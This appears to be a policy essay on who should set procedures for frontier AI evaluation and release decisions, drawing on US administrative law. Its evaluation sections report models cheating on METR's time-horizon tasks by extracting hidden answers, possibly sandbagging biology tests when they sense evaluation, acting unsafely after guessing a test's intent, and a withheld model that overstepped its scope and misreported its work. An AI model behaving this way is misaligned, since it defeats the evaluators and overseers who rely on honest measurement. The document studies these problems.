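# Who should set procedural requirements for frontier AI evaluation and release decisions

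## What is being decided, and what counts as a procedural requirement?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company that trains it, the developer, usually also decides whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards. Before deciding, the developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Governments and researchers have argued for some years about who should set the rules for this decision. Part of the argument is about the outcome, meaning how dangerous a released model is allowed to be. Another part is about procedural requirements, which are rules for how the decision is made. They cover which tests the developer must run, who sees the results, what reasons the developer gives and who can object. Developers, regulators or courts could each set these requirements.

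Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for public rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have it, and that models spread fast. If they are right, much depends on what happens in the weeks before release.

### From the first test to the release

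Capability tests usually come first. The developer, sometimes with outside help, looks for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant scored about 61% on a virology test, excluding questions it refused, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

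Someone has to choose which dangers to test for. Developers set out how they test for severe risks and respond to them in documents called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. It reports that Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Someone also has to choose how thoroughly to test the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its later users will, and that small changes in a prompt can change the score.

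The developer then compares the results with thresholds, which are descriptions of capabilities that call for stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. People at the company have to judge what is meaningful, since no test score can determine it, and they sometimes choose the more cautious label. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" three models as High in two categories. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies stop when a model reaches a threshold, while others respond by adding safeguards. They also found that many companies leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires.

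In practice, safeguard tests overlap with capability tests. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and four days later reported a problem with a variant that lacked the system-level classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biological requests. This variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA order screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio thought the early result mattered because users can get past classifiers and developers can switch them off for trusted customers. OpenAI could have called it irrelevant, since the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Choosing which configuration to test and which failure to repair before launch therefore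 also requires judgement.

The written criteria for internal sign-off, where the findings are brought together, are thin. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and leave it implicit how the risks add up. OpenAI commits to holding back a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. That leaves much open, as two decisions from September 2026 show. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, together with stronger protections. Later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not keep well enough within its permitted scope and fell short in how it told users about the work it had done, according to *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại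 an toàn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên. OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for either fault.

By the time a company signs off on a model's release, its own staff may have been using the model for a while. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Outsiders know much less about the decision to start using a model internally than about the decision to release it, although companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

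The developer then publishes a report, which most companies call a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers resistance to misuse, behaviour in realistic work and capability thresholds, and includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. This card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are each dated the day the model was released, so readers get the reasons for the decision when it has already taken effect. The text can also change afterwards. In a change log, OpenAI (2026) recorded additions to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 and 29 September, one of them about updated alignment tests.

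A developer can release a model in stages and give some users access that others don't get. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a preview and wrote that it would continue testing during that period, before wider availability. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to give a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small group with separate approval. A rule about "release" therefore has to specify which of these events it covers.

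### Telling procedure from substance

A procedural requirement governs how someone makes a decision, while a substantive requirement governs which decisions are allowed. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a developer could fully comply with the rule and still eventually release any model it liked. If it could, the rule is procedural.

A requirement to run a test is procedural on this definition, since a developer can run the test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. It becomes substantive if it includes a pass mark. Even without one, the choice of test has some substantive effect, because a developer that must test for help with biological weapons but not for manipulation will probably spend its effort on biology.

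A requirement to publish reasons is also procedural, though what a developer publishes can bind it later. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model until certain safeguards work, the state can hold it to that substantive limit, even though the developer, not the legislature, chose it.

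"Do not release above this risk" is the plainest substantive rule of the four, but someone must still decide how to measure the risk, what margin for error to allow, and who rules when two measurements disagree. The EU Code of Practice shows how close a procedural rule can come to a substantive one. In the passage that METR reproduces, the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model in question has not reached, but lets them decide where to set those tiers.

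A rule that developers must wait 30 days before release is the hardest to classify. It is procedural because the developer may release whatever it likes on the thirty-first day, but for a month it works as a ban. A 30-day wait starting at SecureBio's first access would have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released publicly 22 days after that access. If a government body can object during the wait, the rule becomes a form of pre-release approval, and the body's power to refuse matters more than the number of days.

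### Who writes, who carries out, who checks

Arguments over whether government or industry should control releases tend to merge three jobs: writing the procedure, carrying it out, and checking that it was done properly. Anderljung and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2023 between setting standards, giving regulators visibility into development, and securing compliance. The three jobs can go to different bodies. For example, a legislature could require certain tests, the developer could run them, and an auditor could inspect the work. A reviewer can also act without a written procedure, as US officials did with some releases in 2026.

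Outside involvement does not by itself create an independent check. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's tests and its candor about the terms were valuable, but it had no mandate to hold OpenAI to a procedure.

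SecureBio kept control of its methods and measured its work against a standard for testers that a third organisation, the AI Evaluator Forum, had written. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, works more independently of developers. Its researchers write their own benchmarks for the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, test new releases on them and publish every result. This gives the public a check on released models, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release them. AI companies still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026.

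### Procedure as a response to poor measurement

If an outcome can be measured, a rule can limit it directly. Ziosi and colleagues use aviation as a comparison, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Crashes are visible, and there is a long record of them. Where the harm is rare or has never happened, a legislature that writes a numerical limit has little to base the number on, and an inspector cannot tell whether a firm has met it. An obvious alternative is to require the firm to look for the danger, record what it finds and explain its choice, since an inspector can at least check whether it did those things.

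Frontier models fit this description poorly enough to make procedural requirements attractive. METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual method, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

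If a law had banned the release of any model with a horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under two of the three scoring conventions and failed under the third. METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on the general trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A procedural rule could have required the tester to decide in advance how to score cheating and to report all three figures, but it would not have made the figures more accurate.

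Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI drew attention to this in September 2025, and newer evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark with tasks ranging from chat to robot control. In hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those in which it continued acting in a simulated environment. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was unsafe in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. This is a correlation, and a blatantly dangerous task might cause both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that the test might be designed to elicit a refusal, decided that the expected response was probably to pour a chemical, and poured it.

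Developers have tried to check whether their models can tell when they are being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the developer's model remarked on being in a test about as often during tests as in ordinary use, except on attempts to break the safeguards. This is somewhat reassuring, but the count would miss a model that suspected a test without writing so. OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model sensed the biology tests and in effect underperformed on them, consciously or not, because one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements where OpenAI's own tests and SecureBio's did not. His explanation is possible, but different tests often give different results for more ordinary reasons.

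*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a promising remedy, in which a developer takes the contexts of past conversations, has the candidate model produce new replies, and uses those replies to estimate how often the model will misbehave after release. This method avoids most of the cues that let a model recognise a test, and it generally predicted behaviour better than traditional evaluations did. Traditional evaluations are still necessary for rare and extreme risks. The method requires records of how people use the product, which the developer holds.

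### Five criteria for choosing who sets the rules

Information is one of five criteria for comparing developers, regulators and courts. Whoever writes a procedure needs to know enough about models to ask for the right tests. Developers start with a large advantage. METR noted that no traditional pre-release evaluation can establish whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

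Developers can have an incentive to release a model because they earn money from a release and lose money from a delay, while much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on others. A regulator may fear blame for a disaster more than it values the timely release of a useful model. Judges have less at stake either way, but they depend on the evidence and arguments the parties present.

A body can be well informed and well motivated and still lack the legal authority to impose a waiting period. A company can bind itself and its contractors, an agency has only the powers a legislature has given it, and a court needs a case and a legal ground for deciding it.

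How quickly a procedure can be amended matters because frontier models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later. A procedure that takes a year to amend would fall several models behind, but one that its author can rewrite in an afternoon gives outsiders little to rely on.

The remaining criterion is the power to enforce requirements when a developer skips a test, hides a result or releases a model early. An outside tester can complain or decline further work. Only a body with legal power over the developer can stop a release or impose a penalty, and it needs enough staff and evidence to act in time.

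## Why can US courts not add procedures of their own to an agency's?

In 1978, in a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that courts reviewing a federal agency's rule generally may not require more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does. This is now fairly settled law. The Act, passed in 1946, sets minimum procedures for federal agencies, which are government bodies that make rules or decide cases under powers given by Congress. Before issuing an ordinary rule, an agency must publish a proposal, let the public comment on it, and publish a concise statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. People whom the rule harms can usually then ask a federal court to review it.

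### The rule on nuclear waste

The Vermont Yankee company had built a reactor at Vernon, Vermont, and needed a licence to operate it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected, and a licensing board began hearings in August 1971. NRDC wanted the board to consider the effects of reprocessing the reactor's spent fuel and disposing of the waste, but the board refused. In November 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing work later passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, decided to address the issue by making a rule for all such reactors.

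The Commission's staff surveyed the environmental effects of the fuel cycle and found that those of reprocessing and disposal were slight. The Commission released the survey and its background documents, then held a two-day hearing in February 1973. The hearing board could question speakers, but opponents could not cross-examine them or use discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. More than 40 people and organisations sent written comments. These procedures went beyond the APA's requirements, since an agency need not hold a hearing for a rule of this kind. In April 1974 the Commission adopted a table of numerical values for the fuel cycle's environmental effects, for licensing boards to add to each reactor's cost-benefit analysis.

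NRDC challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that heard most challenges to agency action. Chief Judge David Bazelon wrote the main opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976). He asked whether the Commission's procedures had been "sufficient to ventilate the issues", and on waste he thought they had not. The weak point was testimony by Frank Pittman, who ran the Commission's waste division, that under normal conditions no radioactivity would ever escape from waste stored in abandoned salt mines. Pittman gave little support for this, and nobody cross-examined him. Bazelon noted that the reactor would produce about 160 pounds of plutonium waste a year, which would have to stay isolated for 250,000 years. The court set aside the parts of the rule on reprocessing and disposal.

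Bazelon wrote that judges were no more expert at designing an agency's procedures than at the agency's own subject. He did not order the Commission to allow cross-examination, and wrote that it could choose among many procedures as long as it produced a real exchange of views. Judge Edward Tamm agreed that the rule had to go back to the Commission, but he did not object to the hearing. He thought the record was incomplete, and would have told the Commission only to explain and document Pittman's conclusions.

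### What the Supreme Court held

At the Supreme Court, the parties disagreed about what Bazelon had decided. NRDC argued that he had merely found the evidence inadequate, but almost immediately after his ruling it had sent the Commission 13 pages of procedures it considered necessary to comply with the ruling, including cross-examination, discovery and subpoenas. Justice William Rehnquist (1978), writing for all seven justices who took part in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, concluded that the appeals court had struck down the rule mainly because it disapproved of the hearing procedures, and that it had no power to strike it down on that ground.

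Rehnquist held that the APA generally sets the most procedure that courts may impose on an agency making rules. The agency must follow at least the procedures the APA requires, and it may add more if it chooses.

Rehnquist left some narrow exceptions. The Constitution's guarantee of due process may require more procedure when an agency singles out a very small number of people on individual grounds, even if it does so through a rule. Courts must also enforce procedures required by other statutes, and under older case law they hold agencies to the procedures in their own binding regulations. Rehnquist left open whether a court could intervene if an agency abandoned a long-settled practice without justification. NRDC cited three earlier rulemakings in which, it said, the Commission had allowed cross-examination, but he replied that three out of many did not make a settled practice.

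A companion case about two reactors planned for Midland, Michigan, shows how far the holding reaches. An expert committee's report on the project mentioned in passing "other problems" that it had discussed in earlier reports. The appeals court thought the licensing board should have sent the report back for an explanation that a layman could follow. Rehnquist found nothing in the statutes that allowed a court to order this. The committee existed chiefly to give technical advice, its earlier reports were open to the public, and no member of the public had asked for a clearer version. On this reasoning, a court can order a plainer public account of a safety judgement only if a law requires one.

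### The reasons behind the holding

Rehnquist gave several reasons, which rest on different premises. One is that Congress had already struck the balance in the APA, a compromise reached after a long political fight, and judges who added procedures case by case would reopen it. NRDC answered that Congress had meant only to set a lower limit, citing a Senate report that called the requirements a minimum and recommended more elaborate procedures for matters of great import. Rehnquist read the same report as leaving that choice to the agencies. His reading fits the passage, which lists things that agencies "might" do but does not expressly rule out a role for courts. This reason has force only where a legislature has struck a balance.

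The Court also relied on agencies' expertise, an argument that did not depend on the APA. For decades it had held that officials who know an industry are better placed than judges, or even Congress, to design procedures for it. But an agency that knows its industry may still treat its critics unfairly. NRDC warned that an agency could drop a procedure because the procedure was embarrassing. Rehnquist replied that the Commission had not departed from any settled practice, so he did not have to say what a court should do when an agency has a bad motive.

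Another reason is that if judges could ask afterwards whether an agency had used the best procedures, no agency could predict the answer, and a cautious one would hold something close to a trial every time. Judges would also have the advantage of seeing the record that a hearing had produced, whereas the agency had to choose the format beforehand. Rehnquist offered no data on how agencies behave, only a reference to a law review article. His prediction is still plausible, because an agency that loses in court may have to repeat years of work, which is a heavier burden than holding an unnecessary hearing.

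The last reason is that judges review whether the whole record supports the rule, and in this kind of rulemaking the record may include material from outside the hearing. More procedure does not necessarily make that record better. If Pittman's testimony gave the rule too little support, the court could set the rule aside on that ground, as Tamm had proposed. The Supreme Court sent the case back for this kind of review. I think the opinion leaves one objection in Bazelon's favor unanswered. Cross-examination can expose a mistake that nobody would notice from reading the transcript, so a record can look adequate because the agency never allowed the question that would have exposed the mistake.

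### Should judges police the process or learn the science?

Bazelon had set out his view four months before his nuclear waste opinion, in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The EPA had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol step by step. People also take in lead from food and old paint, so no single study could show how much harm the lead in petrol did. A three-judge panel set the rule aside, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four.

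Bazelon voted to uphold the rule, but he disliked how his colleagues had worked through the medical studies. He called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. Judges with opposing views could each produce a plausible but simplistic account of the data. He argued that judges would do more good by insisting on a process that exposed the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public.

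Judge Harold Leventhal, who also voted to uphold the rule, thought this came close to giving up judicial review. Congress gives agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts will check how they use them. Judges already learn enough about technology to decide patent cases, and reviewing an agency requires less knowledge because they only need to tell whether it acted irrationally. Leventhal argued that a court that approved a technical decision without understanding it would lend its authority to something it had not checked. The D.C. Bar has called the exchange between the two men the debate of the decade.

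They agreed that judges should show restraint, so the dispute is about which kind of review judges are less likely to get wrong. The lead case gives Bazelon some support, because the majority found a convincing pattern in many inconclusive studies, while Judge Malcolm Wilkey, in dissent, considered much the same material speculative. He pointed out that the other government departments that had commented on EPA's earlier drafts had rejected its conclusions.

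But the judges found the procedure no easier to assess. EPA had published its final health document on the same day as the rule, without a formal comment period on the document. Wilkey considered this unlawful, but the majority thought the companies had received enough notice in practice. Bazelon complained that the court had to reconstruct EPA's steps by inference, yet he concluded that this had not harmed the companies. The D.C. Circuit had itself given EPA 30 days to reach a decision in October 1973, and Judge George MacKinnon argued that this deadline had made proper notice and comment impossible.

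Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled out Bazelon's approach in Vermont Yankee. It did not formally adopt Leventhal's, but a court that must review an agency's decision without adding procedures has to examine the evidence to some degree.

### What judges can still review

In a case about car safety, the Court showed how demanding that review can be. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It assumed manufacturers would put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration decided the benefits no longer justified a cost of around $1 billion and repealed the requirement.

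Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, held that the agency had not adequately explained the repeal. It had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Under what lawyers call "hard look" review, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to its choice. A court will normally set a rule aside if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is wholly implausible. Judges may not supply reasons that the agency did not give. The manufacturers objected that an order to consider airbags imposed the kind of procedural requirement that *Vermont Yankee* forbids. The Court replied that it had prescribed no procedure and that the agency remained free to decide how to study the question.

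An agency can lose in court before the judges consider its reasons for acting. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must decide for themselves whether a statute authorised the agency to act before asking whether it acted sensibly.

The nuclear waste rule returned to the Supreme Court in June 1983, the same month as the airbag decision, in Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC. InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, traces the case to the Court's 1978 order. The D.C. Circuit had struck down the rule again, this time for its substance, because it objected to the Commission's assumption that a sealed waste repository would leak nothing. The Supreme Court upheld the rule without dissent. It held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. The Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and had balanced the optimistic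 assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere.

Together with the airbag case, this suggests that judges are stricter about making an agency explain its decision than about checking its forecasts. They ruled against the highway agency because it had left out an option, but upheld the nuclear agency's decision because it had addressed the uncertainty in its forecast. Judges would probably also defer to a regulator's prediction of how people would misuse a new AI model, provided the regulator was open about how uncertain the prediction was.

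In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015), the Supreme Court relied on Vermont Yankee to reject the D.C. Circuit's longstanding rule that an agency must use notice and comment before significantly changing a firm interpretation of its own regulation. The case began after the Department of Labor reversed its position on overtime pay for mortgage-loan officers in 2010 without asking for comments, and their employers' trade association sued. The Court ruled for the department, with no dissents, because the APA expressly exempts interpretations from notice and comment. The department still had to give reasons for the change if someone challenged it as arbitrary.

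A court can also add to an agency's work by asking for a longer study. The D.C. Circuit had blocked a planned 88-mile freight railway in Utah, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*. It thought the agency's environmental impact statement should have said more about the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. In Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), all eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that the governing principle "can be stated in a word: Deference", according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025). The Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects. Even when a study falls short, a court need not always suspend the decision while the agency repairs it,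 according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

It is unclear how much this decision changed the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought it followed from existing precedent. The law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree about how much changed.

### Procedure under other names

Lawyers doubted that Vermont Yankee would restrain the lower courts as much as its language suggested. Within months, Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) described the decision's likely impact as "widely disputed". Since then, the main criticism has been that judges still add procedures under other names.

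*The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) lists several requirements that appeals courts have added to the APA. An agency's proposal must adequately foreshadow the final rule, and the agency must disclose the data it relies on and answer well-supported criticism in its final statement. The Act's text requires only a notice that describes the proposal or its subject, a chance to comment, and a "concise general statement".

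The duty to disclose data comes from Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus, a 1973 D.C. Circuit decision about cement plants. In 2008 the same court relied on that decision to make the Federal Communications Commission release parts of staff studies that the agency had blacked out. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, accepted that the precedent bound him but wrote that nobody could reconcile it with the text of the APA or with Vermont Yankee. Pierce finds this persuasive and thinks the same argument would work against the airbag decision. When Congress passed the APA, the Supreme Court had most recently explained "arbitrary and capricious" in a 1935 case. In that case it upheld a government order because a lawyer could suggest a plausible justification, and it required no findings, evidence or explanation from the agency.

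Judge Bazelon wrote in 1976 that whether a court sends a rule back for more evidence or for better procedures, the administrator learns that the minimum procedures were not enough. An agency that has lost in court because its testimony was thin may well hold a fuller hearing next time, even though no court ordered it to.

The two kinds of order still differ in practice. If a court had ruled the evidence on waste inadequate, the Commission could have commissioned a report, called another witness or changed the rule, but an order to allow cross-examination would have left it no such choice. The criticism is therefore strongest against the duty to disclose data, which requires an agency to take a particular step before it decides. It is weaker against review of reasons, because the APA itself requires a concise statement of basis and purpose and directs courts to set aside arbitrary decisions.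 Judges who ask for reasons are at least building on that text, even if they ask for far more than a concise statement.

Despite his doubts about the text, Pierce wants the Supreme Court to keep the duty to give reasons. New presidents increasingly try to reverse what their predecessors did, and he thinks requiring evidence for each reversal protects the country from violent swings in policy. The justices still apply the duty, including in a unanimous decision in 2025. But the duty has a large gap. The Court has held that the APA does not apply to the president, who is not an agency, and Pierce notes that no statute requires a president to give such reasons.

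Vermont Yankee addresses the fairly narrow question of who may add procedures once a legislature has set a minimum. The agency may add them, and the legislature may raise the minimum, but a reviewing court generally may not add any. The case does not establish how high the minimum should be, or who should write the procedures where no legislature has set one. It also concerned a public agency using powers that Congress had given it, so it leaves open whether the same reasons hold for a private company.

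## Which administrative procedures could a release decision borrow?

In a hypothetical case, a developer has results from two evaluations eleven days before the announced release of a new model. Both tested whether the model gives novices serious help in making a known biological threat. The company's own team puts the model just below the threshold in the developer's safety framework. An outside tester, which gave the model more attempts and better tools, puts it just above. The extra safeguards required above the threshold will take another three weeks to finish. Under the framework, an internal safety committee decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but there is no rule for conflicting tests. The chief executive has already told investors the launch date.

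Administrative law offers government agencies several procedures for acting on conflicting evidence. Some are for writing general rules, and others are for deciding individual cases. Here the general question is what a developer should do whenever two tests conflict, and the specific question is whether this model may launch on the 20th. In a 1947 case about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why an agency needs both kinds of procedure. It thought agencies should make rules in advance as far as they can, but some problems can't be foreseen, some vary too much for any rule to cover, and an agency may have too little experience to turn a tentative judgement into a fixed rule. Biological testing of frontier models presents the same difficulties.

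### Public comment on the rules for testing

Notice and comment suits the general question of how to handle conflicting tests. The developer would publish a draft rule, for instance that the higher score counts until an independent expert has explained the gap. It would then invite comments and answer the important ones when it published the final version. A statistician might ask how far apart two scores must be before they conflict, and a virologist might object that neither test covers the hardest step in the laboratory. It is too late for this process eleven days before launch, because commenters need weeks. The developer also can't publish the details of a dangerous biology test.

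Administrative procedures can take a great deal of time and work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles. The revision took three years and changed one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and introduced the rule with a 200-page preamble.

Caputo also describes how well-resourced groups use the procedure. Companies that take part regularly aim their comments at the assumptions a court is most likely to question. Agency lawyers concentrate on those comments, even when an advocacy campaign has sent a million form letters, and agencies negotiate in advance with the groups most likely to sue. A developer could similarly evade the procedure by settling the text with its largest customers and then publishing a draft it doesn't intend to change. AI-generated comments would also make it easier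 to overlook a comment from an expert, such as a virologist.

Scholars disagree about whether such procedures slow rulemaking in general, an effect they call ossification. Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that they do. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee later tested the claim on several decades of federal rules and found fairly weak support for it. Richard Pierce replied in 2012 with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, and Caputo sides with McGarity and Pierce. The effect is hard to measure, partly because agencies issue many routine rules quickly, which can keep the average time short even when a few contested rules take years. Counts of finished rules also omit any that agencies were deterred from starting. A rule on biological thresholds would probably be contested, so the particle standard is a more relevant comparison than the average rule, though it is a single example that Caputo chose to illustrate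 the problem.

### Reasons written before the launch

The 1947 case came from a dispute that had already reached the Supreme Court once. The managers of Federal Water Service, a utility holding company, bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the SEC was considering successive plans to reorganise it. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have given the managers more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it relied on principles that courts had developed for trustees and refused to let the managers convert their shares on the same terms as everyone else.

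*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned an SEC order against managers who had bought their company's stock during its reorganisation. The SEC had based the order on principles of equity from earlier court decisions, but the U.S. Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The SEC's lawyers offered a better argument, based on the agency's experience of how much power managers hold during a reorganisation. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the decision. Since then, courts have judged an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

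To borrow this rule, the developer would write and date a memo before the 20th that set out both results, explained why the committee preferred one of them, and named the people who decided. If anyone challenged the release later, the company would have to defend it using the reasons in that memo. If the company launched because investors expected it to, and a month later explained that the outside tester's tools were unrealistic, the later explanation would not count under the Chenery rule. Writing the memo might also make the committee notice that it does not yet have a good reason.

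This is probably the least demanding procedure, since it takes a few people a few days. It also helps reviewers who know little about biology. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that courts can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even when they cannot tell whether it decided correctly.

A decision-maker can satisfy the duty and still get its way. After losing in 1943, the SEC reconsidered the plan and reached the same result, this time citing its experience with reorganisations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947. The managers gained little except an explanation they could dispute. A developer's lawyers could likewise draft a memo to survive criticism, and staff could keep awkward messages out of the file. A court can send an agency's order back, but sending back a release decision achieves much less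 once the public has the model. Someone outside the launch team would therefore have to read the memo before the 20th.

### Keeping to published rules

The chief executive's promise to investors raises a different problem, because the framework gives the decision to the safety committee. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar arrangement in a deportation case. By regulation, the US Attorney General had given a Board of Immigration Appeals his power to suspend deportations. He appointed the Board's members and could dismiss them. Joseph Accardi, who had entered the country without a visa, asked for a suspension. In October 1952, while his appeal to the Board was pending, the Attorney General announced a plan to deport certain "unsavory characters". The Board ruled against Accardi, who alleged that the Justice Department had circulated a confidential list of 100 names, including his, to the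 Board.

In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Attorney General could not bypass the Board or dictate its decision while the regulation remained in force. If Accardi could prove his allegation, he was entitled to a new hearing before the Board.

A developer under the same duty could not let its chief executive tell the committee what to conclude. To raise the threshold or give the chief executive the final decision, the company would first have to publish the change, so it could not quietly redefine the threshold during the eleven days. A sensible version would go further than Accardi and prevent any change from applying to a model already under test. The duty costs little money, but it can make a company follow a bad rule. If the framework names a test that later proves faulty, the company may have to delay a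 harmless model until it changes the framework.

Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the Board was part of the Attorney General's own office, so its decisions were legally his. A chief executive could make the same argument about an internal committee. The majority answered that if a regulation gives someone discretion, that person has to use their own judgement.

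Proving that a superior dictated a decision is hard. Accardi got the chance to try, but he lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955). The Board members had testified that they made up their own minds. Only one of the five had known that the deportation programme covered Accardi, though another said he might have known. The Attorney General who had started the programme testified that there was no list. Justice Hugo Black dissented. He did not believe that officials who held their posts at the Attorney General's pleasure could have been unaware of a programme he had publicised so widely. Members of a company's safety committee who own its shares and know the launch date are under much the same pressure, even if nobody gives them an order.

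A company that must follow whatever it publishes also has a reason to publish vague commitments, because a reviewer will then struggle to show that it broke them.

### Comparing the alternatives

The committee in the invented case is arguing about which test to believe, but it might do better to ask what else the company could do. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to ask that question. An agency that plans an action with significant environmental effects must study those effects, compare alternatives, and publish a draft for comment and then a final impact statement. It must normally wait at least 30 days after the final statement before it decides, and it does not have to choose the least harmful alternative.

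An impact statement for the model would compare a launch on the 20th with a three-week wait for the safeguards, a release to a small group of vetted customers, and a public release that blocks most biology questions. Some of these options would be reasonable whichever test is right. A company could describe them in a few pages and avoid the delay of a full impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 full statements. The median time from the first public notice to the final statement was 2.2 years for those finished in 2024 and 2.8 years for 2019 to 2024 as a whole. Agencies completed 118 of the 1,903 within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. In 2023 Congress set a deadline of two years, which is still far too long for a developer that releases a new model every few months.

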